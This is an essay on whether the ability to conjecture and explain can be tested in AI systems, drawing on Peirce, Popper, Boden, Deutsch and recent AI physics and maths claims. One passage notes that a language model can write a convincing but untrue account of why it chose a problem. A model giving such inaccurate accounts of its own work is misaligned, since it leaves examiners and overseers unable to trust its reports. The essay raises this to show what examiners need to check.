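# Can the ability to conjecture and explain be measured in AI systems?

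## What conjecture and explanation are, and what a test would have to show

Some philosophers and AI researchers hold that general intelligence requires the ability to create new explanations, and that present AI methods, including those behind large language models, cannot produce that ability. Together, these two statements make up the missing-ability claim. The claim matters greatly for forecasting artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning an AI system that can think, plan, learn and solve problems about as well as a person.

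Many forecasts of AGI extend a trend, such as growth in computing power or in test scores. If the claim is right, those trends measure something other than progress toward AGI, which requires a discovery that nobody has made. *Why I no longer find rationalist AI safety arguments*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, concludes that AGI "will not emerge from scaling". Another post there, *Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI*, gives a different list of missing abilities, including generalization and learning from little data, and adds that the need for them makes AGI's date hard to predict, because progress in basic science is hard to predict. The discovery could come early as well as late. Salvaggio (2026), in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, disputes the claim, made in a *Nature* commentary, that AGI has already arrived. These writers disagree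 about what current systems are doing, which ought to be testable.

Engineers built machines that produce language without a full account of how people produce it. So it looks weak to argue that we cannot program a machine to create explanations because we don't know how people create them. The claim that AI systems cannot create explanations probably has to be judged by what the systems can do.

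### Predicting an eclipse and explaining one

An explanation is an account of why something happens. A rule can predict that something will happen without explaining why, as the eclipse tables of ancient Babylon did.

Babylonian astronomers relied on the Saros, a cycle of 223 lunar months (about 18 years) after which eclipses recur in nearly the same pattern. Brack-Bernsen and Steele's *Eclipse Prediction and the Length of the Saros in Babylonian Astronomy* describes how they used it to predict the dates and times of possible eclipses. Each cycle contains 38 eclipse possibilities, and Caeno's *Saros Innards* gives their spacing as 33 gaps of six months and 5 gaps of five months, which add up to 223. An astronomer with such a table only had to count, and this worked rather well. *Babylonian Predictions of Lunar and Solar Eclipse Times* compared 40 recorded predictions of lunar eclipses with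 modern computation. More than half matched eclipses, visible somewhere on Earth, in which the Moon entered the dark central part of the Earth's shadow, and most of the others matched fainter eclipses in which it passed only through the outer shadow.

The table doesn't explain the number 223 or the occasional five-month gaps, but a theory of orbits explains both. The Moon goes dark when it passes through the Earth's shadow, which can happen only at full moon. Most full moons pass above or below the shadow, because the plane of the Moon's orbit is tilted about five degrees from the plane of the Earth's. A full moon is eclipsed only when the Sun is near one of the two points where the Moon's path crosses the Sun's, and the Sun reaches one of them about every 173 days. Six lunar months last about 177 days, so each count of six overshoots by roughly four days. After seven or eight counts the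 error has grown to about a month, and a single five-month gap removes it. The whole pattern repeats after 223 lunar months because they last almost exactly as long as 38 of the 173-day intervals (both are about 6,585 days, and they differ by half a day).

The theory also covers cases that no table contains. For example, it implies that if the Moon's orbit were in the same plane as the Earth's, there would be a lunar eclipse every month. Predictions also improved. *The Saros cycle and Edmond Halley*, an astronomy page from the University of Nevada, Las Vegas, lists Halley's forecast of the total solar eclipse of 3 May 1715 among the first high-precision forecasts.

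The tables are still useful. The historian Rochberg (2018) considers models that give access to phenomena "without necessitating a heavy ontological burden", that is, without a commitment about what underlies them. Such a model is enough for someone who wants to know when the next eclipse is due. But an examiner who scores only predictions cannot tell someone who has the table from someone who understands the orbits, at least until the questions go beyond the table's range.

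### Guesses and their criticism

Logicians before about 1865 commonly sorted arguments into deductive and inductive ones. The American philosopher and physicist Charles Sanders Peirce argued that there was a third kind, and set the three side by side in *Deduction, Induction, and Hypothesis* (1878). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Charles Sanders Peirce* runs one example through all of them, an urn full of red balls:

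- Deduction: all the balls in this urn are red, and these balls came from this urn, so these balls are red. If the premises are true, the conclusion has to be.
- Induction: these balls came at random from this urn, and they are red, so all the balls in the urn are red.
- Abduction: all the balls in this urn are red, and these balls are red, so these balls came from this urn.

Induction and abduction can both reach false conclusions. Abduction does so easily, since another urn may hold red balls too, but it is the only one of the three whose conclusion explains where the balls came from. Peirce later turned the three into stages of scientific work. An inquirer notices a surprising fact and guesses a hypothesis that would make it unsurprising (abduction), works out what else would be true if the hypothesis were (deduction), and runs experiments to check those predictions (which Peirce came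 to call induction). If the predictions fail, the inquirer guesses again.

The urn makes abduction look easier than it is, because the reasoner already knows about the urn. One of Peirce's own examples is closer to science: people find fish fossils far inland and suppose that the sea once covered the land, an idea somebody had to think of. In Peirce's general formula for abduction, we observe a surprising fact C, C would be a matter of course if A were true, and so there is reason to suspect that A is true. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt objected in 1958 that A already appears in the second premise, so the reasoner must have thought of it before the inference began. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Peirce on Abduction* agrees with him on this point. The formula describes how to take a guess seriously, but not how anyone comes up with it.

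Later writers therefore separate selective abduction, where a doctor picks the likeliest of the known diseases, from creative abduction, where a researcher first forms the notion of a new disease. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Discovery*, it is still an open question whether the distinction is sharp or gradual. Either way, a multiple-choice test of hypotheses can only measure selection. The claim that AI systems lack the ability to conjecture and explain is about creative abduction. *LLMs can't jump* (Zahavy, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, states this claim in Peirce's terms and calls abduction "a creative leap that invents a cause for a singular phenomenon".

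The philosopher Karl Popper rejected induction altogether. He held that theories are conjectures, guesses that people put forward to solve a problem and then try to refute, rather than summaries of observations. In *Conjectures and Refutations* (1962), he recalls opening a lecture in Vienna by telling physics students to observe carefully and write down what they had observed. They asked what they were supposed to observe. The lecture illustrated his view that observation requires a problem and a point of view first. He thought the same held for repetition, because no two events are perfectly alike, so one event counts as a repeat of another only to someone who already treats certain features as important.

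A theory can be tested only if it rules out some possible observation. Einstein's theory of gravitation implied that stars near the Sun would appear slightly out of place during an eclipse, and if the expedition of 1919 had clearly found no such shift, the theory would have been refuted. Popper contrasts this with the psychology of Alfred Adler, which traced behaviour to feelings of inferiority. It could explain both a man who pushes a child into the water to drown it, because he needs to prove that he dares to commit a crime, and a man who dies trying to save the child, because he needs to prove that he dares to rescue it. Adler's followers saw this perfect fit as a strength, but Popper saw it as a weakness, because no behaviour could ever count against the theory. The physicist David Deutsch, who builds on Popper, adds that a good explanation is hard to vary while still explaining what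 it is meant to explain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* points out that refutation is less clear-cut in practice than in logic, since an observation that seems to refute a theory may itself be a measurement error, and that Popper allowed for this.

### New to whom?

Popper had little interest in where conjectures come from. He considered that a question for psychology, with no bearing on whether a conjecture survives testing. Hans Reichenbach called the two sides the "context of discovery" and the "context of justification", terms that Aufrecht (2010), in *Values in Science*, dates to 1938. For most of the twentieth century, philosophers of science studied justification rather than discovery.

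That division works for judging theories, since the theory of orbits is equally good whoever wrote it down, but it doesn't work for judging a thinker. If a language model writes out general relativity, the theory will pass every test physicists have devised for it. Those tests won't show whether the model could have come up with the theory, so a test of the ability to conjecture and explain has to look at discovery.

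A test of conjecture and explanation needs a distinction that the cognitive scientist Margaret Boden draws in *Creativity in a Nutshell*. She calls an idea psychologically creative if it is surprising, valuable and new to the person who has it, and historically creative if, as far as we know, nobody has had it before. Boden imagines a twelve-year-old girl who has never read *Macbeth* and who compares the healing power of sleep to someone knitting up a ravelled sleeve. Shakespeare said it first, but the girl's remark is no less imaginative. Boden adds that the remark might count for less if an adult had been steering the conversation towards figures of speech and had mentioned some of the key ideas.

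A test of this ability requires an idea that is new to the thinker. A model that arrived at special relativity with access only to the physics known in 1900 would have shown the ability, even though physics gained nothing. It is hard to check whether an idea is new to a language model, because its training data contains more text than anyone could read and may include the idea in other words. Historical newness is therefore useful as evidence, since the model cannot have copied an idea that nobody had before. The drawback is that nobody yet knows whether such an idea is right, whereas textbooks already give the answer for an old discovery.

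Boden counts unfamiliar combinations of familiar ideas, such as the comparison of an atom to the solar system, as one of three kinds of creativity. The second kind explores an existing style of thought. The third, which Boden considers the deepest, changes the style itself, so that people can think what they could not have thought before. This account also weakens the common complaint, repeated in *Why I no longer find rationalist AI safety arguments*, that language models only "remix" their training text, because a model that only recombined ideas could still be creative in the first sense.

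### How present language models are made

Developers train a language model in two main rounds. In the first, they collect trillions of words of text and split them into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, takes in a stretch of this text and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The training program then adjusts the numbers slightly to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. This training lowers the sum of −log p(next token | tokens so far) over the whole collection. In the second round, called reinforcement learning, the model writes many answers to a question and a scorer grades them. The scorer may be another model that imitates human preferences, or a program that checks a mathematical result or runs a piece of code. Training then makes the kinds of answer that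 scored well more likely.

Both sides of the dispute can appeal to this training recipe. The first round of training rewards only prediction, which suggests that the network learns to predict without explaining, as a very large table of eclipses does. But working out the astronomy may be a good way to predict an astronomer's next sentence, and the training formula doesn't determine whether a network does that. The second round looks more like trial and error, though people supply the questions and the scorer.

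### Four questions to put to any test

1. Was the idea new to the system? An answer can get in through the training text, through a search during the test, or through a hint in the question, as with Boden's schoolgirl.

2. Was the idea good? Novelty alone is cheap, and Boden remarks that a computer could turn out new combinations "till kingdom come". Somebody or something has to sort them. Experiments and proofs do it best, but often slowly, and opinions about an untested idea are much weaker evidence. Even among scientists, whether a hypothesis is interesting depends on what other theories are current.

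3. Does the idea explain, or only predict? BACON, a program that Herbert Simon and colleagues described in 1981, recovered Kepler's third law from data by looking for regularities among the numbers. The law relates a planet's distance from the Sun to the length of its year, and gives no reason for the relation. An examiner who wants to detect an explanation can ask what would change if the supposed cause were absent, and which observation would count against the account.

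4. Who chose the problem? Popper granted that engineers could build an "induction machine" that finds laws in a small artificial world. But its makers would first have to decide what the world consists of, which things count as similar and what sort of law to look for, and so they would have solved part of the problem for it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports much the same limit in programs like BACON, which could not determine for themselves which data were relevant. Deutsch gives this question more weight than most people do: human thinking, in a passage that The Decoder quotes, is "primarily about choosing motivations". It is possible to ask too much here. Plenty of doctoral students work on a problem that a supervisor picked, and some of them still find an explanation that nobody had thought of.

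## Deutsch's view that general intelligence is the ability to create explanations

Deutsch, a pioneer of quantum computing, has given one of the fullest defences of the missing-ability claim in his book *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) and in *Creative Blocks*, an essay for the magazine *Aeon* that the Oxford Martin School (2012) carries in abridged form. In the essay, he says both that AGI must be possible and that sixty years of research had made no progress towards it, two views that people rarely hold together.

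### From universal computers to explanations

Deutsch bases the first statement on physics. A universal computer can run any program that any other computer can run, given enough time and memory. Deutsch holds that the laws of physics allow such a machine to simulate any physical object as accurately as we like. A brain is a physical object, so some program would do everything a brain does. People, chess programs and language models therefore differ in their programs, not in what their hardware could in principle compute.

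Deutsch went through these steps again with the psychologist Steven Pinker in *David Deutsch & Steven Pinker (First Ever Public Dialogue)*, published by Joseph Walker. Pinker accepted them, and both men agreed that nearly all the work remains, because a universal computer has almost no knowledge built in. The argument rules out hardware as an obstacle but doesn't show whether a trained language model already contains the right program.

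Deutsch thinks that a program with artificial general intelligence (AGI) would create new explanations by conjecture and criticism. He thinks that this ability makes something a person, and that apes lack it, since gorillas learn useful behaviours from each other without understanding what the behaviours are for. He infers from the small difference between human and chimpanzee DNA that the ability cannot take much information to specify, and that "just a single idea" may separate us from AGI.

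Deutsch next argues that nobody can derive explanations from data. In the full *Aeon* essay, he gives the example of calendars. He had seen thousands of them, and the year always began with 19 until the years began with 20, which didn't surprise him. He also expected years to begin with 19 again some 17,000 years later, although nobody has ever lived through such an interval. He expected both changes because he knew how calendars work, which isn't written on the old ones. One could object that other data, about how people count, would have led to the right prediction. Deutsch would reply that somebody still has to guess that counting matters here.

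Deutsch also argues that engineers can't use reward to train a program to create explanations. A chess program's goal never changes. In *Beyond Reward and Punishment*, Deutsch (2019) writes that every improvement since Alan Turing's first design in 1948 came from confining the program more tightly to moves likely to reach that goal. A person playing chess can instead decide to lose, play for the most interesting position, or invent a different game. Someone looking for an explanation needs this freedom, because they don't know beforehand what a good one will look like, and they revise their aims as they go. Deutsch concludes that building a better chess program or chatbot isn't progress towards AGI. *Knowledge Creation and its Risks* (Siskin) summarises a talk in which Deutsch called AI "the opposite of AGI".

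When the 2012 essay appeared, a reader objected in the LessWrong post *link david deutsch on why we dont have agi yet* that AI had made real progress, for instance with networks that calculate probabilities. Deutsch's later essay contains a reply. Bayesian updating, which shifts probability between hypotheses as evidence comes in, can choose among hypotheses or fine-tune them, but it can't supply a new one. This is the same distinction as between selective and creative abduction, and Deutsch seems to be right on this point about the methods of the time.

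Deutsch's argument has held up less well on language. He wrote in 2019 that humans learn language by conjecture and criticism, that imitating new and complex behaviour is impossible without understanding what its parts are for, and that no AI could do it. Language models have since learned to write fluently through training on prediction and reward. Either they conjecture in some form, or learning a language doesn't require conjecture. Gustav Söderström, the co-president of Spotify, put a similar choice to him in September 2025 in *The beginning of infinity*, a podcast episode from the AI company Sana. Deutsch replied that the models don't do what people do, and that much of what people do, such as adding 357 to 753, creates no knowledge either. This reply preserves his main claim, which is about new explanations, but it also means that fluent language is weak evidence of the ability to create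 them, in a machine or a person.

### Must a creative system choose its own goals?

In his conversation with Pinker, Deutsch illustrates why a thinker needs freedom by supposing that somebody in 1900 had built a machine to find out how to produce as much electricity as people would want in 2000. Part of the answer was nuclear power, which depends on properties of the uranium atom that physicists had hardly begun to explore. A designer who limited the machine to the subjects that looked relevant in 1900 would have ruled out nuclear power without knowing it.

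Pinker granted that such a machine would need to be unlimited in what it could know, but asked why it would also need to be unlimited in what goals it could have. A thermostat, for example, has a goal that it cannot evaluate. Deutsch replied that a creative machine would have to decide whether to pursue steam, electrochemistry or sunlight, and would need values it could change to make that decision.

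Pinker's argument seems stronger. The machine must be free to choose its sub-problems, but it could do that while keeping the goal of producing electricity, as many engineers do for their whole careers. If Pinker is right, a system can show that it creates explanations while working on an assigned problem, as long as it finds some of the smaller problems itself. Deutsch's view implies that assigning the problem leaves out part of what an examiner should look for.

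### Explanations that are hard to vary

Many guesses can fit the same facts. Deutsch considers a guess a good explanation if changing its details would stop it from explaining those facts.

His example in *The Beginning of Infinity* is the seasons. In the Greek myth, Hades, god of the underworld, abducts Persephone, who must return to him for part of every year. While she is away, her mother Demeter, goddess of the harvest, makes the earth cold and barren out of grief. Almost every detail could be replaced without making the explanation worse. Persephone might return to Hades for revenge instead of because of a bargain. The gods could also be different, and in a Norse version winter comes when Freyr is losing his war against the forces of cold. If Greek travellers had found that Australia has summer during the Greek winter, the storytellers could have added that Demeter chills only the lands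 near her.

The modern explanation is that the Earth's axis is tilted by about 23 degrees and keeps pointing in the same direction while the Earth orbits the Sun. Each hemisphere therefore tilts towards the Sun for half the year, when it gets longer days and more direct sunlight, and away from it for the other half. The explanation fails if any of these details change. With an upright axis there would be hardly any seasons, and if the axis turned during the year so that its northern end always tilted towards the Sun, the north would have permanent summer. Without modification, the explanation also accounts for Australia's summer in December and for seasons on Mars, whose axis is tilted too.

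A testable explanation isn't necessarily a good one. *Book Review*, a post about Deutsch's book, illustrates this with the hypothesis that eating a kilogram of grass cures a cold. This is easy to test but not worth testing, because there is no account of how grass would cure a cold or why it takes one kilogram and not two.

An examiner could try to turn the criterion into a score by listing the details of an explanation, replacing each one with an alternative, and counting how many of the altered versions still account for the facts. The myth would do badly and the tilted axis well. However, the count depends on how the examiner divides the explanation into details and which alternatives they think of. Also, only someone who understands the subject can decide whether an altered version still explains the facts. Deutsch makes the same complaint about the Turing test, in which a judge tries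 to tell a program from a person by talking to it, because the test needs a judge who can think.

Statistics offers a more mechanical version. Suppose, for simplicity, that the tilt theory allows only January to be the coldest month in Greece, while the myth allows any month. If the myth gives each month a probability of 1/12, finding that January is the coldest favours the tilt theory by a factor of 12. This measures how much a theory rules out, which is part of what Deutsch wants. But the Babylonian eclipse table would also score very well, even though it doesn't explain anything. Its figure of 223 months is extremely hard to vary, because changing it to 224 would immediately make the predictions wrong.

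The LessWrong post *the worldview of david deutsch* quotes Deutsch's objection to scoring explanations by probability. If a theory has probability q, its denial has probability 1 − q, but the denial of a good explanation doesn't explain anything. Quantum theory and relativity contradict each other, so the probability that both are true is zero, yet physicists with both theories understand more than physicists with neither.

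The criterion is probably more useful as a guide for questioning a system than as a numerical score. An examiner can ask why it is one kilogram and not two, or what would happen if the axis were upright, and check whether the answers follow from the explanation or the system has to invent something new each time.

### The quantum gravity test

On 24 September 2025, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, was in Berlin to collect an award from the publisher Axel Springer. According to Telecomlive's *‘Would that be enough to convince you’*, Axel Springer's Mathias Döpfner asked Altman on stage about his favourite book, *The Beginning of Infinity*, and then surprised him by connecting its author, David Deutsch, live from Oxford.

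Altman responded to Deutsch's remark about Einstein and general relativity with a hypothetical, quoted in Windows Central's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says GPT-8 will be true AGI*. In a few years, a model called GPT-8 would work out quantum gravity, the theory that would reconcile general relativity with quantum physics. It could also tell the story of how it did so, which problems it had been thinking about, and why it decided to work on that one. Deutsch agreed that this would convince him.

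The Decoder reports that answer together with Deutsch's view that nobody can test for AGI the way engineers test software. The two are more compatible than they seem. To test software, an engineer specifies what the program should produce from a given input and checks that it does. Deutsch denies that an AGI has any such specification, but in the same essay he shares Turing's supposition that "we'll know an AGI when we see one". Although nobody can write an answer key for quantum gravity, physicists could still recognise a good answer, much as examiners recognise a good thesis.

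Altman's test also can't rule out general intelligence. Passing it would show that a system has general intelligence, but an AGI might fail by declining to take part. Deutsch imagines a school that teaches disobedience and ends the term with a disobedience exam, in which students would presumably get extra credit for not turning up.

The Berlin answer is harder to reconcile with what Deutsch said in the Sana interview. When the company's founder, Joel Hellermark, asked what a sign of AGI would be, Deutsch said it would be a book or paper explaining what general intelligence is and why a program with a certain property would have it, not something in the machine. *Creative Blocks* likewise treats progress in philosophy as a prerequisite for AGI. Yet if GPT-8 met Altman's conditions after ordinary training, engineers would have built an AGI without any such theory. Deutsch could accept that,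 because evolution produced people without a theory of intelligence. But he would have to give up the prerequisite, so he has accepted a test that could refute part of his own view.

A language model can write a convincing account of why it chose a problem even when a user typed the problem in, so examiners would need to compare the account with records of what people asked for, what the model read, and which ideas it tried and dropped. Windows Central raises a different doubt, that a model might solve quantum gravity and still be poor at most other things. Deutsch's uranium example suggests that a narrow system would probably get stuck, because nobody knows beforehand which subjects a deep problem will draw on. This is a reason to expect a model that solved quantum gravity to be capable in many subjects, but it doesn't prove it.

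In November 2026, something happened that looked like Altman's case. Venkatesa Chandrasekaran, a Stanford physicist who also works at OpenAI, posted an 83-page paper proposing a quantum theory of gravity. According to VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026), he worked on it with OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra across roughly 400 million tokens. Altman shared the paper, and it spread widely.

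The physicist Oppenheim (2026), in *Has AI come for quantum gravity?*, judged that the paper doesn't come close to establishing such a theory. He works on a competing theory, but his reasons are specific. He had a group of AI agents list the known obstacles to the paper's approach and check the paper against each of the 21 they found. The paper solves one minor obstacle, sidesteps seven, assumes six away and doesn't mention the other seven. For instance, it adopts the central symmetry of general relativity as an axiom, without showing that any theory satisfies its axioms. Oppenheim did not check every detail of the agents' work, but he knows the field well enough to be confident of the conclusion.

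The paper therefore falls short of the first half of Altman's test. It also has a human author, and there is no sign that the model picked the problem. Even a better attempt would be hard to assess, because, as Oppenheim points out, physics has no equivalent of a computer checking a mathematical proof line by line. He instead proposes some quick checks: a candidate theory should give the right entropy for black holes by counting their microscopic states, have the symmetry of general relativity, and turn into general relativity in the classical limit. A theory could pass all three and still be wrong. Since experiments on quantum gravity are so difficult, the assessment of GPT-8 might depend for years on physicists' opinions of its work.

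### Could any behaviour count against the view?

AI systems solved some of the most famous problems in mathematics in the second half of 2026, including the Riemann hypothesis. Deutsch does not seem to have commented publicly on these results. In the Sana interview a year earlier, he called language models very useful and said he perhaps wrote twice as fast with them, but he saw no sign of AGI.

The results on hard math problems are probably compatible with Deutsch's view. In *What Does AI Solving Hard Math Problems Really Mean?*, the astrophysicist Frank (2026) points out that people gave the systems both the problems and the history of earlier work on them. A proof also has a fixed standard of success, as checkmate does in chess, and Deutsch has always classed chess playing as AI rather than general intelligence.

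Critics would say that Deutsch's view makes it much too easy to dismiss what AI achieves. In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, the computer scientist Aaronson (2026) complains of a "neverending shell game" in which sceptics deny that AI will do something, watch it happen, and then say that only the next thing would really count. Aaronson doesn't mention Deutsch, but the charge is easy to extend to him. If every success is reclassified afterwards as mere AI, then no behaviour could count against Deutsch's view, which is the fault Popper found in Adler's theory.

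Deutsch responded to a version of this complaint in 2012. *Creative Blocks* mentions the saying that people call "human intelligence" whatever they can't yet program, and quickly dismisses it as an excuse for the field's failure. His record is a better defence than that passage. The people Aaronson criticises named a feat, such as solving a Millennium Prize problem, and withdrew it once a machine had managed it, whereas Deutsch named the creation of explanations and has kept to it. He rejected the Turing test in 2019, when chatbots were still easy to catch out, and in Berlin he publicly accepted a result that would change his mind.

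Deutsch might add that a claim about what intelligence consists of is philosophy, which people criticise by argument and not by experiment. That is fair for his definition, but it doesn't apply to his claim that present methods can't produce the ability to create explanations, because that claim is about what machines will and won't do.

The Berlin test sets too distant a goal. No physicist has passed it, failing it proves nothing, and any lesser achievement leaves Deutsch's view unchanged. The mathematician Timothy Gowers has taken a bigger risk of being proved wrong. He suspects that models lack a sense of which directions are worth trying, partly because published proofs leave out the dead ends. The Next Web's *The AI maths breakthroughs everyone quotes are counterexamples, not proofs* reports that he will consider this hurdle cleared when a model finds a proof as surprising as the 2016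 solution of the cap-set problem, which concerns how many points a certain kind of grid can hold with no three in a line.

Deutsch could take a similar risk without changing his theory, and this is probably the best reply to the charge. He believes that prehistoric people created explanations whenever they worked out why a neighbour was cutting a groove in a piece of wood, and that once in a long while one of them thought of a better way to make a campfire. He thinks children create explanations all the time. If such small explanations count for people, they ought to count for machines. If a system with no assigned problem noticed something odd, asked why it happened, and guessed a cause that survived testing, it would have done what Deutsch says no present program can do. Quantum gravity still has one advantage as a test, because no model can have been trained on the answer.

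## The view that present models lack the step from observations to new theories

Several critics, unlike Deutsch, name the part they think present programs are missing. This makes their arguments easier to test than his, because a missing part should cause a particular kind of failure.

### Why Einstein gave up a theory that worked

*LLMs can't jump*, by Tom Zahavy of Google DeepMind, starts from a diagram that Einstein drew in a letter to Maurice Solovine. In the diagram, a scientist jumps from sense experience to a set of axioms, deduces consequences from the axioms, and compares those consequences with experience. Zahavy thinks that language models have mastered induction, which he equates with finding statistical patterns, and are quickly mastering deduction, but that they lack the jump, or abduction. According to The Decoder's *Language models can't spark scientific revolutions, but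 world models might*, he accepts that they can do selective abduction, which is choosing among known causes, and thinks they lack only the creative kind.

His example is general relativity. In Newton's theory, an object has an inertial mass mᵢ, which determines how hard it is to accelerate, and a gravitational mass m_g, which determines how strongly gravity pulls on it. A falling object obeys mᵢa = m_g g, so its acceleration is a = (m_g/mᵢ)g. All objects therefore fall equally fast only if m_g/mᵢ is the same for all of them. Newton confirmed with pendulums that the two masses are equal to within one part in a thousand. Laplace improved this to one part in ten million, and Eötvös to one in a billion.

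The only known anomaly was in the orbit of Mercury, whose closest point to the Sun shifted by about 43 arcseconds per century more than it should have. Mercury orbits the Sun about 415 times a century, so the error was less than a ten-millionth of the angle it travelled. Astronomers blamed an unseen planet they called Vulcan. This was a reasonable guess, since similar reasoning had led them to Neptune in 1846.

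Zahavy uses these figures against the theory that discovery is data compression, the search for a short program that reproduces the observations. A system built on this theory learns by reducing the difference between its predictions and the observations. Newton's theory left almost no difference to reduce, so nothing would have pushed the system towards another theory, and it could have accounted for Mercury's orbit by adding Vulcan. Zahavy argues that a preference for simpler theories would not have led the system to general relativity, because that theory became simple only at the end. Before then, Einstein had to bring in curved geometry, and for two years he defended ten complicated equations with no clear geometric meaning.

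Einstein started from a thought he had in 1907, that a person falling from a roof would feel no gravity. He also imagined a physicist in a closed box that accelerates through empty space. Everything the physicist lets go of seems to fall at the same rate, as it would on Earth. Einstein concluded that the accelerating box is physically equivalent to a box at rest on Earth. This equivalence principle explains why inertial and gravitational mass are always equal, which was a coincidence in Newton's theory.

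So there had been something to explain all along, but physicists couldn't have found it from prediction errors, because Newton's theory made no wrong predictions about the two masses. A Babylonian astronomer with a perfect eclipse table would also have had no errors to show that eclipses needed explaining.

Zahavy concedes that AI systems might be able to do much of the rest of Einstein's work. He thinks a modern language model, if given Einstein's physical assumptions, could plausibly derive general relativity. In 1913, Einstein and the mathematician Marcel Grossmann came very close to the right equations but dropped them because they mistakenly thought the equations didn't reduce to Newton's law when gravity is weak. Zahavy thinks current systems could find such a mistake by testing which assumptions to drop. He even thinks an AI system could have noticed the original conflict between Newton's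 physics and the theory of electromagnetism, much as it finds a bug in a program.

This last concession weakens his argument, because a conflict between two theories is also an error that a system can try to reduce, and developers can reward a model for resolving it. The history shows that fitting observations doesn't explain how Einstein found his theory, but this doesn't mean a system trained to predict could never find one. A trained system can have abilities that nobody rewarded directly. Einstein, for example, could devise a theory of gravity even though evolution never selected his ancestors for doing so.

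Zahavy's view predicts that a model that knows only the physics of 1907 would patch Newton's theory if asked for a better theory of gravity, but would get much further if also given the equivalence principle. A model that came up with the principle by itself would refute his view.

### Would a simulated world help?

Einstein found the equivalence principle by imagining what a person would feel, and Zahavy considers this kind of imagining essential. He therefore proposes giving AI systems simulated worlds to act in. He doesn't think video generators are enough, since they show an apple falling only because apples fall in their training videos. He has more hope for successors to Genie, a Google DeepMind system that generates worlds which respond to actions. In such a world, an AI system could cut the cable of an elevator and see what happens inside.

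It isn't clear that this would have led to general relativity. A simulator trained on everyday scenes would learn everyday physics, which Newton's theory describes almost perfectly. It would show objects floating inside the falling elevator, but Newton's theory predicts that too. Einstein went further and claimed that the equivalence also holds for light and clocks, and no simulator built from what people had experienced by 1907 could have shown him that.

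Balani and Panda (2026), in *LLMs Don't Pay for the Jump*, doubt that abduction needs a body. In 1900, Max Planck solved a problem about the radiation of hot objects by assuming that energy comes in packets of size E = hν, and he didn't need to simulate any bodily sensation. This seems right, but it doesn't answer Zahavy's point about prediction error, because Planck was working on measurements that existing theory got badly wrong. Balani and Panda suggest that a system needs a physical mechanism that gives its errors serious enough consequences to force a revision, and that a model whose weights stay fixed while it runs has no such mechanism. It is hard to see why the consequences have to be physical, since a model can drop a failed hypothesis halfway through an answer without any change to its weights.

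### Novel or good, but not both

Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, thinks the missing part is evaluation. In *AI Creativity and Discovery*, a talk he recorded for a workshop in 2026, he tells an old joke about a reviewer who calls a paper novel and good, except that the good parts aren't novel and the novel parts aren't good. He thinks this describes all generative AI trained by supervised learning, meaning training on examples to imitate. The output is good when it follows the examples and novel when a random choice leads away from them, but never both.

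Sutton describes discovery as trying many things (variation), seeing which of them work (evaluation) and keeping the best (selective retention), as evolution and science both do. A language model has variation, because it chooses its words partly at random. But Sutton says that supervised training leaves it with no way to evaluate its output while it is running, so it can't keep the best. If a user asks for twenty pictures and picks one, the whole process counts as discovery, but the user did the evaluating.

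His claim that nothing can be novel and good at once is too strong. Suppose a model picks two random 30-digit numbers and adds them. If it has learned addition properly, the sum will be correct, and almost certainly nobody has written down that calculation before. The example shows that random choices and learned rules can work together, though the result isn't much of a discovery. A model could also learn to evaluate ideas from examples, since its training text contains referee reports, corrections and arguments about failed proofs, but experiments are needed to find out how well it does so.

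Sutton exempts many systems from his criticism. He credits AlphaGo, the mathematics system AlphaProof and the programming agent Claude Code with real discoveries, and he accepts that developers have extended some language models beyond supervised learning. Developers also train the leading models of 2026 with reinforcement learning, and people often use them with tools that run code or check proofs. His argument therefore applies to a type of model that researchers now rarely use alone for difficult work. *Sutton Says Supervised Generative AI Can't Discover. Half of That Holds* (2026), an unsigned commentary in The Context, similarly concludes that his criticism holds for the bare model but not for systems built around one.

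The same commentary repeats an objection from an online discussion that reinforcement learning mostly helps a model find answers it could already find. Suppose a model solves a problem in 1% of attempts. The chance that at least one of 500 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 99%. If training raises the success rate to 50%, the model does far better on a single attempt but hardly any better on 500. Training also can't make a solution more common if the original model would practically never produce it, because that solution never earns a reward.

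This limit matters less when a system can keep partial results. Suppose an idea takes ten steps, and the model gets each of them right one time in ten. Getting all ten right in one go would take about ten billion attempts on average. If the system can check each step before it moves on, it needs about a hundred attempts at single steps. But it has to recognise a good step when it finds one, and for a new theory that may be as hard as making the guess. In 1913 Einstein failed to recognise that his equations were nearly correct, and dropped them for worse ones.

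If Sutton is right, a model trained only on examples should do no better than chance at picking the best of its own new ideas, and a system like AlphaProof should stop making discoveries if its proof checker is removed and not replaced.

### What experts know before they write it down

Harry Collins, a sociologist who has studied gravitational wave physicists for 45 years, argues in *LLMs can't do frontier science because they can't invent new language* (September 2026) that intelligence belongs to a society, as English does, and that people are wrong to look for it inside a single brain or machine. The essay appeared days after OpenAI reported that one of its models had solved the Navier–Stokes problem about fluid flow, an announcement that many mathematicians criticised. Collins's argument allows for such results, because he accepts that computers can make discoveries in closed spaces such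 as chess, mathematics or protein folding, where everybody agrees on the objects and the rules. At the frontier, scientists still have to settle what counts as data and invent the language to describe it, which he thinks only members of their community can do. Kepler, for example, had to separate the data from the noise, whereas the program BACON received numbers that already fitted his laws.

Collins and Thorne (2026), in *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse*, add that new knowledge starts in conversation and gets into print late. When scientists first tried to build a certain high-voltage gas laser from circuit diagrams, they naturally put its heavy capacitor on the bench, and the laser didn't work. Those who had spent time with a successful group mounted the capacitor upside down just above the electrode. This kept the connecting wire short enough for the laser to work, though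 many builders copied the arrangement without knowing why it mattered. A language model trained on the published diagrams would presumably have made the same mistake.

Collins also once sent physicists a professionally written paper that attacked the standard way of detecting gravitational waves, and asked whether they would follow it up. They said no, mostly because of the style, the author or the journal, which they had never heard of. One volunteered that he knew about "the risk in missing an unknown Einstein". Collins and Thorne argue that a system which relied on the statistics of published text would reject every radical idea, because no published text supports such an idea at first.

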